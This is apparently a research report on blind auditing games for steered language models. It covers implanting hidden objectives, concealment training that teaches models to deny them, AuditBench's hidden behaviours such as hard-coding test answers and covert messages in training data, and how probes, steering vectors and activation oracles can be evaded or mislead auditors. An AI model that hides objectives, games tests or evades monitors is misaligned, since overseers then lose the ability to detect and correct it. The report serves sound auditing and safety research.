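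A worse problem with that order is that concealment training could bring the objective back. To ensure the AuditBench models kept their behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour into the concealment data. In a steered model, those demonstrations would teach the behaviour that steering had kept out. The replica's recipe also reinforces its objective. One of the preferences in the invented documents is a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws caused by training, so training a model to hide such flaws teaches it one of the behaviours that define the objective.

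The replica's recipe also requires conversations in which the model confesses. If steering had worked, the steered model would have little to confess, so its concealment data would differ from the unsteered model's.

The red team would do better to teach the objective and the denials together, with the vector present throughout. It would collect the confessions once, from an unsteered model, and use the same data for every model trained on that objective. The clean twins would answer the same questions with true denials, so that auditors couldn't identify a model by its practised denials. Steering might affect the objective and the denials differently. A model could keep the objective but admit to it, or lose the objective and still deny it, so the red team should measure behaviour and confessions separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did after each stage of the replica's training.

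This partly answers the critic, because the steered and unsteered models share the same concealment data. If auditors find surviving objectives less often in the steered models, concealment training alone can't explain the difference, though it could still interact with steering. A few models with no concealment training would help separate the effects of steering and concealment training. The blind game at Anthropic is a precedent, since its saboteurs had no training in evading an audit.

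Training concealment before steering would instead test whether steering can remove an objective that a model already hides. A developer might face this problem after starting from someone else's model. Grant and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism about visible traits. One model's evil score fell from 34.3 to 2.1 after further training on similar data with steering, but only to 30.3 without it. For a concealed objective, the red team should compute the vector from the original model, because the model that hides the objective may not show the trait even when asked.

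### Objectives that depend on context

Both objectives in the worked example can appear in ordinary conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as the AuditBench behaviour of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The sycophancy vector matches this objective fairly well, but it would be present in every training conversation, including those where the assistant behaves normally. If the earlier arithmetic is right, steering would make the model flatter everyone less and leave the difference between the two groups in place.

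Adding this objective to the design would require 24 more models. The survival check would have to compare answers to Anthropic researchers with answers to other users, because an average over both could look normal. The context is part of this objective, unlike a training prompt that becomes a trigger by accident. An auditor who reports only that the model is sometimes too positive has found the trait but missed whom the model favours. The referee should decide before the game how much credit to give for that.

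## What it means for auditors to lack the steering directions

Once the red team has built the models, the organisers have to decide what to tell the auditors about the training. A "blind" auditor might not know that anyone steered the model, or might know everything except the numbers in the vector. The five levels below are a proposal for distinguishing these cases.

| Level | What the auditors know | What the game then tests |
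|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers fine-tuned the model | Whether an ordinary audit catches objectives that survive steering |
| 2 | Developers may have steered it, against an unnamed trait | Whether knowing about the method helps auditors choose better tests |
| 3 | The name of the trait | Whether auditors can tell if a known trait survived |
| 4 | The name and the vector | Whether having the vector makes that easier |
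| 5 | The name, vector, layer and dose | How well a developer's own staff could do with the full record |

A level 1 auditor is closest to the position of an outsider examining an unfamiliar model. A level 2 auditor has reason to try prompts that resemble the training data and to distrust a reassuring reading along an obvious trait vector. A level 3 auditor has a yes-or-no question to answer instead of an open-ended search.

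Level 5 adds the layer and dose, which let an auditor recreate the training conditions and then lower the dose step by step to see how the behaviour changes. The dose is also a clue to how much of the trait remains, since weaker steering tends to leave more of it.

Levels 4 and 5 need a rule for which vector to give auditors of the control models. The organisers could give every auditor the sycophancy vector and say only that the developers may have used it. If auditors instead received whichever vector the red team had used, anyone given the pirate vector would know that it offered little protection against a serious flaw.

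### Reasons for withholding the vector

One reason to withhold the vector is that it reveals the trait. An auditor can add it to the original model and read the outputs, and a few gushing answers would identify a sycophancy vector. This is a good reason to withhold it at levels 1 and 2, but not from auditors who already know the trait. It also assumes that the trait matches the model's objective. If the objective is to please reward models, the sycophancy vector would lead auditors to look for flattery instead of more relevant evidence, such as chocolate in the model's recipes.

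A second reason is that auditors might trust the vector too much. We expect a low reading along it whether the training removed the trait or only moved it, so auditors can't tell from the reading which happened. But they could use the vector to push the finished model slightly towards the trait, or compare the vector with a new one computed from the model's own bad answers. It is hard to predict whether these uses outweigh the false reassurance, so auditors may do worse with the vector than without it.

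The third reason is that real developers have no vectors for traits they did not foresee, and an independent audit most needs to catch those traits. Withholding the sycophancy vector only roughly imitates this situation, because the red team did foresee sycophancy and the steering has already changed it. The six models trained on an objective with the pirate vector are a better imitation, because their steering targeted something unrelated to the objective. The organisers should report results for those six separately.

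### Measuring what the vector is worth

A company's own auditors would have the steering vector, so one could object that a blind game tests a handicap they don't face. The organisers can address this by having the same models audited at several levels of access. They can restart an automated auditor for each level, but they would need different human auditors for each one.

All arms need the same scoring rule. Auditors at level 3 and above already know the trait, so naming it should earn no credit. Instead, auditors in every arm could say whether the model still has the objective and, if it does, supply a prompt that brings it out.

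Suppose that auditors detect 40% of surviving objectives at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 65% at level 4. Giving them the name then raises detection by 20 points, and adding the vector raises it by only 5 more. If the organisers compared only levels 2 and 4, they would attribute all 25 points to the vector. They also need the false-alarm rate in each arm, because auditors who know what to look for may simply accuse more models.

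If the steering vector helps auditors only a little, the results of a blind game apply fairly well to internal auditors too. If it helps a lot, a clean audit by outsiders who lacked it deserves less trust, and developers have a reason to share it with them.

### Rebuilding the vector from a list of traits

Withholding the vector achieves little if auditors can make their own. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi tested how widely the public recipe for extracting vectors works. They described 53 traits, from sarcasm to a clinician's empathy, and tried to extract a vector for each from two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They added the vectors at different layers and strengths and had a language model score the answers.

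In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 of the traits. The model already showed another 24 strongly without steering, and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, the numbers were 18, 29 and 5. The recipe produced no vector for the remaining trait, "evil", because the model refused to write the evil examples. Sycophancy responded to steering in both models, so an auditor in the proposed game could very probably rebuild a working sycophancy vector.

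The computing time would not stop a serious auditor. For Qwen3-8B, testing one trait at five layers and six doses took 9.6 hours on a single processor, so all 53 traits would take about three weeks. Most of that time is spent on steering, which an auditor who only wants the vectors could skip.

Refusals are not much of an obstacle either. Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a public version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to complete requests with little regard for honesty or consent. When they added the vector to the ordinary model, its evil score reached 61.6 out of 100 at the most effective layer and dose.

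An auditor's substitute vector doesn't have to match the developer's closely. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the later models. So a vector that works may not be the only one for its trait, or a complete one, as Zeng and colleagues caution.

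A level 2 auditor could use a library of rebuilt vectors to work out which trait the developers had steered against. Grant and colleagues' steered model read lower along the evil vector than the original did, so an auditor who compared a model with its original along 53 vectors might notice one unusually large drop. The auditor could use that drop to choose which trait to test, though not to establish whether the trait was gone. This is a guess from one experiment, and related traits might well drop together.

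To hide the vector, the organisers must therefore hide the trait, which is difficult when the trait is sycophancy. An auditor who knows only that steering took place would probably try evil, sycophancy and hallucination first, because many published experiments use them. A secret preference for one country's interests would be harder to guess, but also harder to steer against. The organisers can at least give each human auditor only one model, so that a lucky guess about one model doesn't help with the others.

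Even if auditors rebuild a vector, it may work in some conversations and not in others. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, researchers re-extracted trait vectors while prompting a model to adopt various personas. The model encoded a trait such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and steering effects and probe accuracy also varied.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a related finding by Gilg and colleagues about a direction that represents how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, activations point strongly along it for creative writing and weakly for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, they point strongly along it for phishing. The direction still tracks preferences, but those of whichever persona is active.

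An auditor who extracts a vector from the default assistant could misread a model whose objective appears only when it plays another character. The developer's vector has the same weakness unless the developer extracted it under that persona. This limits what anyone can learn from a trait vector, but it does little to keep the trait secret.

### Traces of the training data

Auditors can also learn about a model's training by comparing the model with its starting checkpoint. Minder and colleagues did this for 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text, subtracted one's activations from the other's at a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into related words and also used them as steering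 vectors.

The results often revealed the subject of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the team steered it with its own activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

An investigator agent with these results and five prompts to try on both models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For details, the agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

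This is a problem for the proposed game, which gives auditors the original Llama as a reference. Withholding it would not help, because anyone can download it. Auditors may not need the exact starting checkpoint. In a test on models trained to believe false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared them with a version from before chat training.

Mixing in unrelated data helps more. The traces seem to arise because every training example shares a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. Adding one web passage for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of passages and examples, the agents generally failed to identify the subject. But mixing also made some models, especially a small Llama, learn the false facts less well.

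The red team could therefore mix unrelated conversations into the training data for all 48 models and run the same comparison itself before the game. If the activation differences still revealed the objective, it could add more of these conversations. Mixing them in would also make the game more realistic, since Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training. The survival check would show whether the unsteered models had still learned the objective.

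From a readable trace of the training subject, an auditor would learn which behavior to investigate, but not whether the model has it. The clean twins for deference learn from the same mistaken users, so both twins might show traces of people getting things wrong, whether or not they still defer.

Steering might leave its own trace, however. If the weights learn to offset a vector present at every token, the difference between the steered model's activations and the original's may contain something like the negative of that vector. An auditor who subtracted this difference from the activations, instead of adding it, might then see the model start to flatter people or talk like a pirate. No one appears to have published this experiment, but the red team could run it in an afternoon.

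Samples of the training data would reveal the trait more clearly. In the proposed design, a single sample could also show auditors the most likely trigger, because every example includes the system prompt that the red team uses as its secret test. An arm that gives auditors samples should omit that prompt.

### Checking whether the blinding held

The organisers are unlikely to think of every leak, so they should measure whether the auditors could tell how the red team had trained each model. After submitting a verdict, an auditor would guess whether the training had used the sycophancy vector, the pirate vector, a random vector or none. Each condition accounts for 12 of the 48 models, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, or for 12 models on average. With one independent guess per model, an auditor guessing at random would get 18 or more right only about 4% of the time.

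This question has to come last because its list of possible answers names the traits, and a person who has seen the list can't take part in a blind arm afterward.

Auditors could score high without a leak. If steering works, auditors who find no objective have good reason to guess the sycophancy vector. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients guess they received the real drug because they feel better. The 24 models trained on clean data largely avoid this problem, because they have no implanted objective for steering to remove. On those models, auditors guessing at random would get six right on average, and would get 11 or more right about 2% of the time.

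Steering on clean data can still make a model less sycophantic than the original, so auditors might recognise a steered model because it is unusually blunt. The organisers can't hide this without changing the model, but they can ask auditors to explain their guesses.

If the auditors beat chance, their verdicts are still useful, but the organisers should describe them differently. Auditors who reliably recognise the sycophancy vector have in effect learned the trait's name, so their results belong at level 3. A score near chance is weaker evidence that auditors cannot identify the condition, because auditors with a true success rate of 35% would reach 18 correct guesses in fewer than half of such games.

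### What outside assessors receive

The realistic level depends on what developers show their auditors. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would usually be at level 1.

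In October 2026, Anthropic brought in six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and let them use internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access as similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publication.

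According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), METR's team can observe the training process, but Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can make exceptions for architecture details that matter to a risk assessment. Other evaluators get less access, and the most restricted see only what Anthropic decides their study needs.

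On these terms, the METR team could presumably find out whether Anthropic had steered a model during training, and against what. It is less clear whether the team could have the vector itself. Sharing the vector and its layer number would disclose something about the architecture, because the vector is as long as the model's activations are wide and the layer number hints at how many layers there are. The team might therefore reach level 3 easily but need special permission for levels 4 and 5.

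OpenAI's arrangements vary by assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of them. Apollo receives selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records". If OpenAI had used preventative steering on a model, those records should include the trait, layer and dose, though the quoted terms do not define what the records contain. One question in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight, which would be hard to answer without such details.

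METR's access at OpenAI covers checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has six weeks of access to a few models, including their unedited reasoning, and can read selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to an employee's access. The terms it lists do not mention activations or weights, and without access to either, a steering vector would be of little use.

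NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. However, Apollo's terms are more explicit about training interventions than the published account of METR's terms at Anthropic.

The public may not learn what the assessors knew. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Transluce plans to publish which of its requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. Auditors of a steered model could similarly state how much they knew about the steering vector without releasing it. Readers could then compare an audit that found no problems with the success rate of auditors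 who had the same knowledge in the game.

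## Which auditing tools stay informative after activations were used in training

Access to a model's activations helps an assessor only if the tools that read them still work, so some researchers want to keep those tools out of training and use them only for testing. If a developer has never trained on a lie detector's output, a negative result on the finished model is independent evidence that the model is not lying. After training on that output, a negative result could mean that the model has stopped lying or that the detector now misses its lies.

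The only published tests of these tools on a preventatively steered model are Grant and colleagues' measurements along the trait vector, so the implications for steering are predictions.

### The dispute over training on internals

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two arguments against training on interpretability. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes agrees with them about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely.

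He makes an exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. If a detector reads the beliefs but its output changes only the desires, training does not directly push the beliefs to become harder to read. He later added the correction that if such a system happens to form a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will still reinforce that plan.

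Nanda, who defends research on such training, answers that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for activations. He thinks activations might help to specify things that behaviour can't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts that there is much of a test to protect yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

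Some of Nanda's critics object less to the research than to frontier companies using the results. They also disagree with him about which way of training with probes is most dangerous. Nanda worries most about probes that developers keep retraining, because the model might end up with representations that no probe can easily read. If the probe is frozen, he expects a new one fitted after training to work. One critic guessed that rewarding a model for a low probe score would do more harm than sending gradients through the probe, because the model would learn to evade other probes too. A middle position is to ask developers to explain why the features they rely on should withstand training better than the misbehaviour does.

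### Adding a vector or training against a probe

The argument for caution assumes that training rewards the model for a good reading. Preventative steering does not, because the vector is fixed and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. The vector can still become misleading as a test, as it did for Grant and colleagues' steered model. If this happens because the weights learn to offset the vector, we expect the problem to affect mainly that vector and others that overlap with it.

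The worry applies fully when the loss includes a frozen probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models that satisfied such a probe still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same researchers also tried what Nanda fears most, adjusting the probe after every update to the model. This raised Qwen3-14B's honesty from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Some of the harmless answers were odd, though. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

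New linear probes still worked on these models. For harmfulness, they had an AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. What Nanda feared did not happen here, but the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, retrained probes also recovered high accuracy, and the original probes stayed more useful after preference training than after being used as a penalty in the loss.

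A working probe shows that the model still represents harmfulness, which even a safe model must do to refuse harmful requests. To learn whether a model has the trait, an auditor would have to apply the probe to the model's own answers and compare the readings with those from a clean model.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of monitoring after training, each of which lets the auditor change more of the original detector than the one before.

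| Level | What the auditor uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same direction that the developers used in training |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at another layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

The Goodfire team tested several of these levels on an image classifier trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, the background always matched the bird, so the classifier could identify the type of bird from the background alone. When the team penalised reliance on the background along one fixed direction, the classifier began to represent the background along a different one. Recalculating the direction every 100 training steps let the penalty track this change.

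In another run, the team made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal at one layer. The original direction then scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers, because the two groups of activations were still spread out differently and the following layers turned that difference into one a linear probe could detect.

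That result matters for CAFT, which deletes directions at chosen layers during training. An auditor who used only linear probes at those layers might miss information that a nonlinear probe, or a probe at a later layer, would find. The parallel is imperfect because Fel and colleagues measured with the erasure in place, whereas CAFT models are deployed without it. To test whether linear probes miss more after CAFT, auditors could compare CAFT models with models that had the same number of random directions deleted, using levels 2 to 4 on both.

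Preventative steering gives less reason to expect this kind of hiding. At the steered layer, adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(h₁ + εv) − (h₂ + εv) = h₁ − h₂

Adding a vector to the activations during training doesn't itself stop a linear probe from telling two contexts apart, although the weights may change in ways that do. We expect level 1 to mislead and level 2 to keep working. One can test this by fitting new probes on models trained with the sycophancy vector, a random vector and no vector, and checking whether accuracy drops only with the sycophancy vector.

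Fel and colleagues tested ways of using probes to train language models. When they trained against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), sending gradients through the probe's score badly degraded the original probe, though a new linear probe recovered the same information. Without those gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable, contrary to the critic's guess that rewards would do more harm. In a harmlessness experiment, they measured harmfulness from a frozen copy of the starting model. At equal usefulness, this reduced harmful behaviour more than the continuously updated probes they tested and preserved monitoring better.

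### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

Probes detect a property specified in advance, but a blind auditor has the harder task of finding an unknown behaviour. AuditBench is the broadest comparison of tools for this task. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play an invented assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model inserts hidden messages about AI welfare only when it believes it is writing training data for other models.

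The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. The first trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained it on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The models often confessed when asked, so the team also trained them against confession. An automated questioner drew out confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. Half the models were trained to imitate the rewritten answers, and the rest were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. The KTO models confessed less than the others. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession give 56 models.

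The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and wrote 25,000 tokens before submitting its ten guesses. The success rates below come from 16 runs for each model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
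| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a passage outside the chat format. The helper model writes many varied prompts for the chosen method, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the same three methods did no better than chat alone.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success rate about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents and then to imitate the rewritten answers. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse there than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

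White-box tools showed the same pattern, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowering it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models trained with KTO. A developer who tested them only on the easiest group would have overestimated how much they help.

In the proposed game, models would learn deference from conversations, so they may be hard to audit, especially if the red team uses KTO to teach the denials. Summaries of the automated test conversations may be the most promising tool for these models, despite a poor overall score. With the summaries, the agent identified deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, probably because deference often takes several turns to show.

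The reward-model objective comes partly from documents, and text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. But even if steering had stopped the model from acting on the objective, a completion might still repeat what the model read about reward models. An auditor would need to confirm the objective in the model's behaviour before reporting it.

Black-box tools do not read activations, so we expect steering to affect them only by leaving less of the objective to find. White-box tools could do worse both because the objective is weaker and because the activations have changed. To separate the two effects, the red team could stop training an unsteered model when it acts on the objective as often as the steered one does. If a white-box tool still succeeds less often on the steered model, the likely cause is the change in activations. Models trained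 with the pirate vector should keep the full objective, so if a tool does worse on them than on unsteered models, the cause would be steering in general.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether each tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent, for three reasons.

The agent sometimes made little use of the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without a helper, it never did. When it could write the start of a model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

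Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on those false leads. After reading the summaries of test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised by itself.

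The agent also had trouble turning clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder flagged features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which pointed almost directly to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew increasingly peppy during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described the rising enthusiasm.

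When the agent did follow up a clue, its success rate could rise sharply. One model in the easiest group was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it did not need the model's activations to find it, since it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the black-box tools that used a helper.

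An auditor's failure with a tool doesn't show that steering made the tool less informative. The organisers should save the tool's output from every run and ask a judge who knows the answer whether each output contained a usable clue. If usable clues are as common in steered models as in unsteered ones, the problem lies with the auditor, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

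### A better honesty vector

Honesty steering had the lowest score in AuditBench, but a later version worked much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026) describes a vector built from 50 invented scenarios. In each, the system prompt tells the model that it has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and an affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions differ only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the activations from the two versions and used the classifier's direction as the honesty vector.

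AuditBench's tool added the same vector to every token's activation. The new methods first score each token's activation for honesty and change it only if the score falls below a threshold. One method then sets the score to a fixed honest value, and the other reflects it across the threshold.

With these methods, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs on document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The researchers credit both the new scenarios and the selective methods, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They did not test the models trained on conversations, on which most tools had failed. They also reported no results on decoys, which matters because the original tool made models confess to faults they didn't have.

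The steering vector came from the original Llama model, before anyone implanted a behaviour, and it also worked on other fine-tuned versions. Llama's honesty on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training on risky financial advice. Steering with the original vector raised it to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with the other. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave this direction largely in place, so an auditor could extract it from a trusted earlier version of a model.

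Preventative steering might make the selective methods less effective. Suppose developers used it against dishonesty, and the finished model's activations shifted towards honesty, as those of Grant and colleagues' model shifted away from evil. More tokens would then score above the threshold, so the tool would leave them unchanged even if the model still lied. An auditor would see little effect and might conclude that the model was hiding nothing.

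To test whether steering during training affects a tool that uses an honesty vector, the red team could train some models with a dishonesty vector and others with a random one. Auditors would then apply the tool to each finished model twice, once with its original threshold and once with a threshold recalculated on that model. If recalculating restores the tool's success, only the threshold was wrong; otherwise, the honesty direction may no longer work. Training with a sycophancy vector should interfere less unless that vector overlaps with the honesty vector, which the organisers can measure beforehand. They should also run the tool on clean models and count how often those models confess to behaviours they don't have.

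### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train an activation oracle from the same base model as the model under study. They insert the studied model's stored activations into the oracle's early layers at placeholder tokens and ask it a question, such as whether a statement is true.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. It answers questions about a system prompt it can't see, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words before or after a passage. All the activations in these examples come from the original model. The team then applies the oracle, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of that model.

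One test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Other models secretly followed encoded instructions, and the oracle recovered those in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for models without the oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right.

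The oracle could also read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For models trained on risky advice, this usually revealed the subject, even though half of their training data was ordinary chat. It worked about as well as Minder and colleagues' method for reading traces of fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues had found that an equal share of unrelated text usually hid the subject. Mixing in conversations may therefore protect the game's secrets less than the red team hopes.

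Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle's answers are often wrong and include no indication of uncertainty. An auditor should therefore treat them as leads to check by talking to the model.

Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe would break activation oracles. For preventative steering, a false alarm seems at least as likely as a missed objective. The oracle receives each activation rescaled to a standard length, so it gets the activation's direction but not its size. Suppose a steered model has no hidden objective and its activations differ from the original model's mainly by a small, constant offset. If an auditor gives the oracle that difference, rescaling makes it as prominent as a large one, and the oracle might describe a slight shift toward flattery or bluntness as if it were important.

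The models trained on clean data would show whether the oracle picks up the steering. Auditors could give it the activation differences for models trained with the sycophancy, pirate and random vectors. If its answers mention pirates only for the models trained with the pirate vector, it is picking up the steering. The organisers could then subtract the activation difference of a steered twin trained on clean data from that of the audited model, and query the oracle again. An outside auditor wouldn't have such a twin, so results with this correction would overstate how well the oracle performs in real audits. The same models would show whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model reports steering offsets as suspicious features.

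### Retraining a copy of the model

The retraining test, which asks whether a trait returns faster than in a control, doesn't depend on reading activations correctly.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026) shows that a small amount of data can bring back a removed behaviour. The researchers edited the five models' weights to remove the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the rate rose to 61%. The same fine-tuning raised the unedited models' refusal rate only from 90% to 94%.

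One model kept 56% of the edit's effect, and another kept none. After reinforcement learning on different data, the average refusal rate was only 7%. An auditor who retrained one copy on one dataset could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The study edited weights directly instead of using preventative steering, and all five models had learned to refuse before the edit. It had no control model that learned refusal from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the earlier learning sped up the return of refusal. An auditor of a steered model wants to know how large that effect is.

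In the one-number picture, the choice of control can reverse the result. Suppose the bad data call for a trait level of 3 and the developers steer with a dose of 3. The model trained on bad data ends at 0, like the original model. A clean twin with the same steering ends at −3, because its data call for a level of 0. If both then train on bad answers without steering, and each moves at a rate proportional to its remaining distance from 3, the time to reach level 1 is

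t = ln[(3 − starting level) / (3 − 1)]

This gives 0.41 for the model at 0 and 1.10 for its twin at −3. The model would seem to relearn the trait suspiciously fast, even though steering had returned it exactly to the original level. The fairer control is a clean twin trained without steering, which also starts at 0. Steering on harmless data pushes sycophancy below its original level, which suggests this problem could arise in practice.

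In the simplest version of that arithmetic, the speed of relearning depends only on the current trait level, so retraining would reveal nothing that a good measurement of behaviour had missed. The test helps only if a model can reuse what it learned before, which the return of refusals suggests but does not prove. Auditors could check this by taking models that start with the same score, training copies of each on 10, 30 and 100 bad answers with several random seeds, and comparing the whole relearning curves.

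Retraining on harmless data might be more revealing. The auditor would fine-tune the steered model and an unsteered clean twin on harmless conversations, then question both under prompts that resemble the original training data. In the earlier example with two contexts, a dose of 3 left the trait at 0 in context A, where the bad examples had appeared, and at −3 in ordinary chat. Further training on ordinary chat would raise the trait there back towards 0. If the weights change both contexts together, the trait in context A would also rise, from 0 towards 3, although the new data contained no bad examples. The clean twin would start at 0 in both contexts and stay there. If the trait returned only in the steered model, the new data could not have taught it.

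## What success rates would license confidence

Suppose that auditors examine four steered models that still have a hidden objective and find it in three of them. That would match the teams' score in Anthropic's first blind game. A developer might draw any of these conclusions from it:

- The auditors' tools work on steered models.
- Steering does not make a model harder to audit.
- A clean audit of a new steered model is good evidence that it has no hidden objective.

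To show that the tools work on steered models, the organisers can use steered models alone, some with a surviving objective and some without. To show that steering doesn't make auditing harder, they also need unsteered models with the same objectives. Steering could make auditing no harder even if the auditors did badly on both kinds of model. An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors rarely miss anything and the new model resembles the ones in the game. Three successes in four attempts are too few to support any of these conclusions.

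### What a handful of models can show

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit an observed score reasonably well. For three successes in four, it runs from 19% to 99%. That score could come from auditors who normally catch one objective in five and got lucky, or from auditors who almost never miss.

| Surviving objectives found | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
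| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 43% to 95% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 51% to 85% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |

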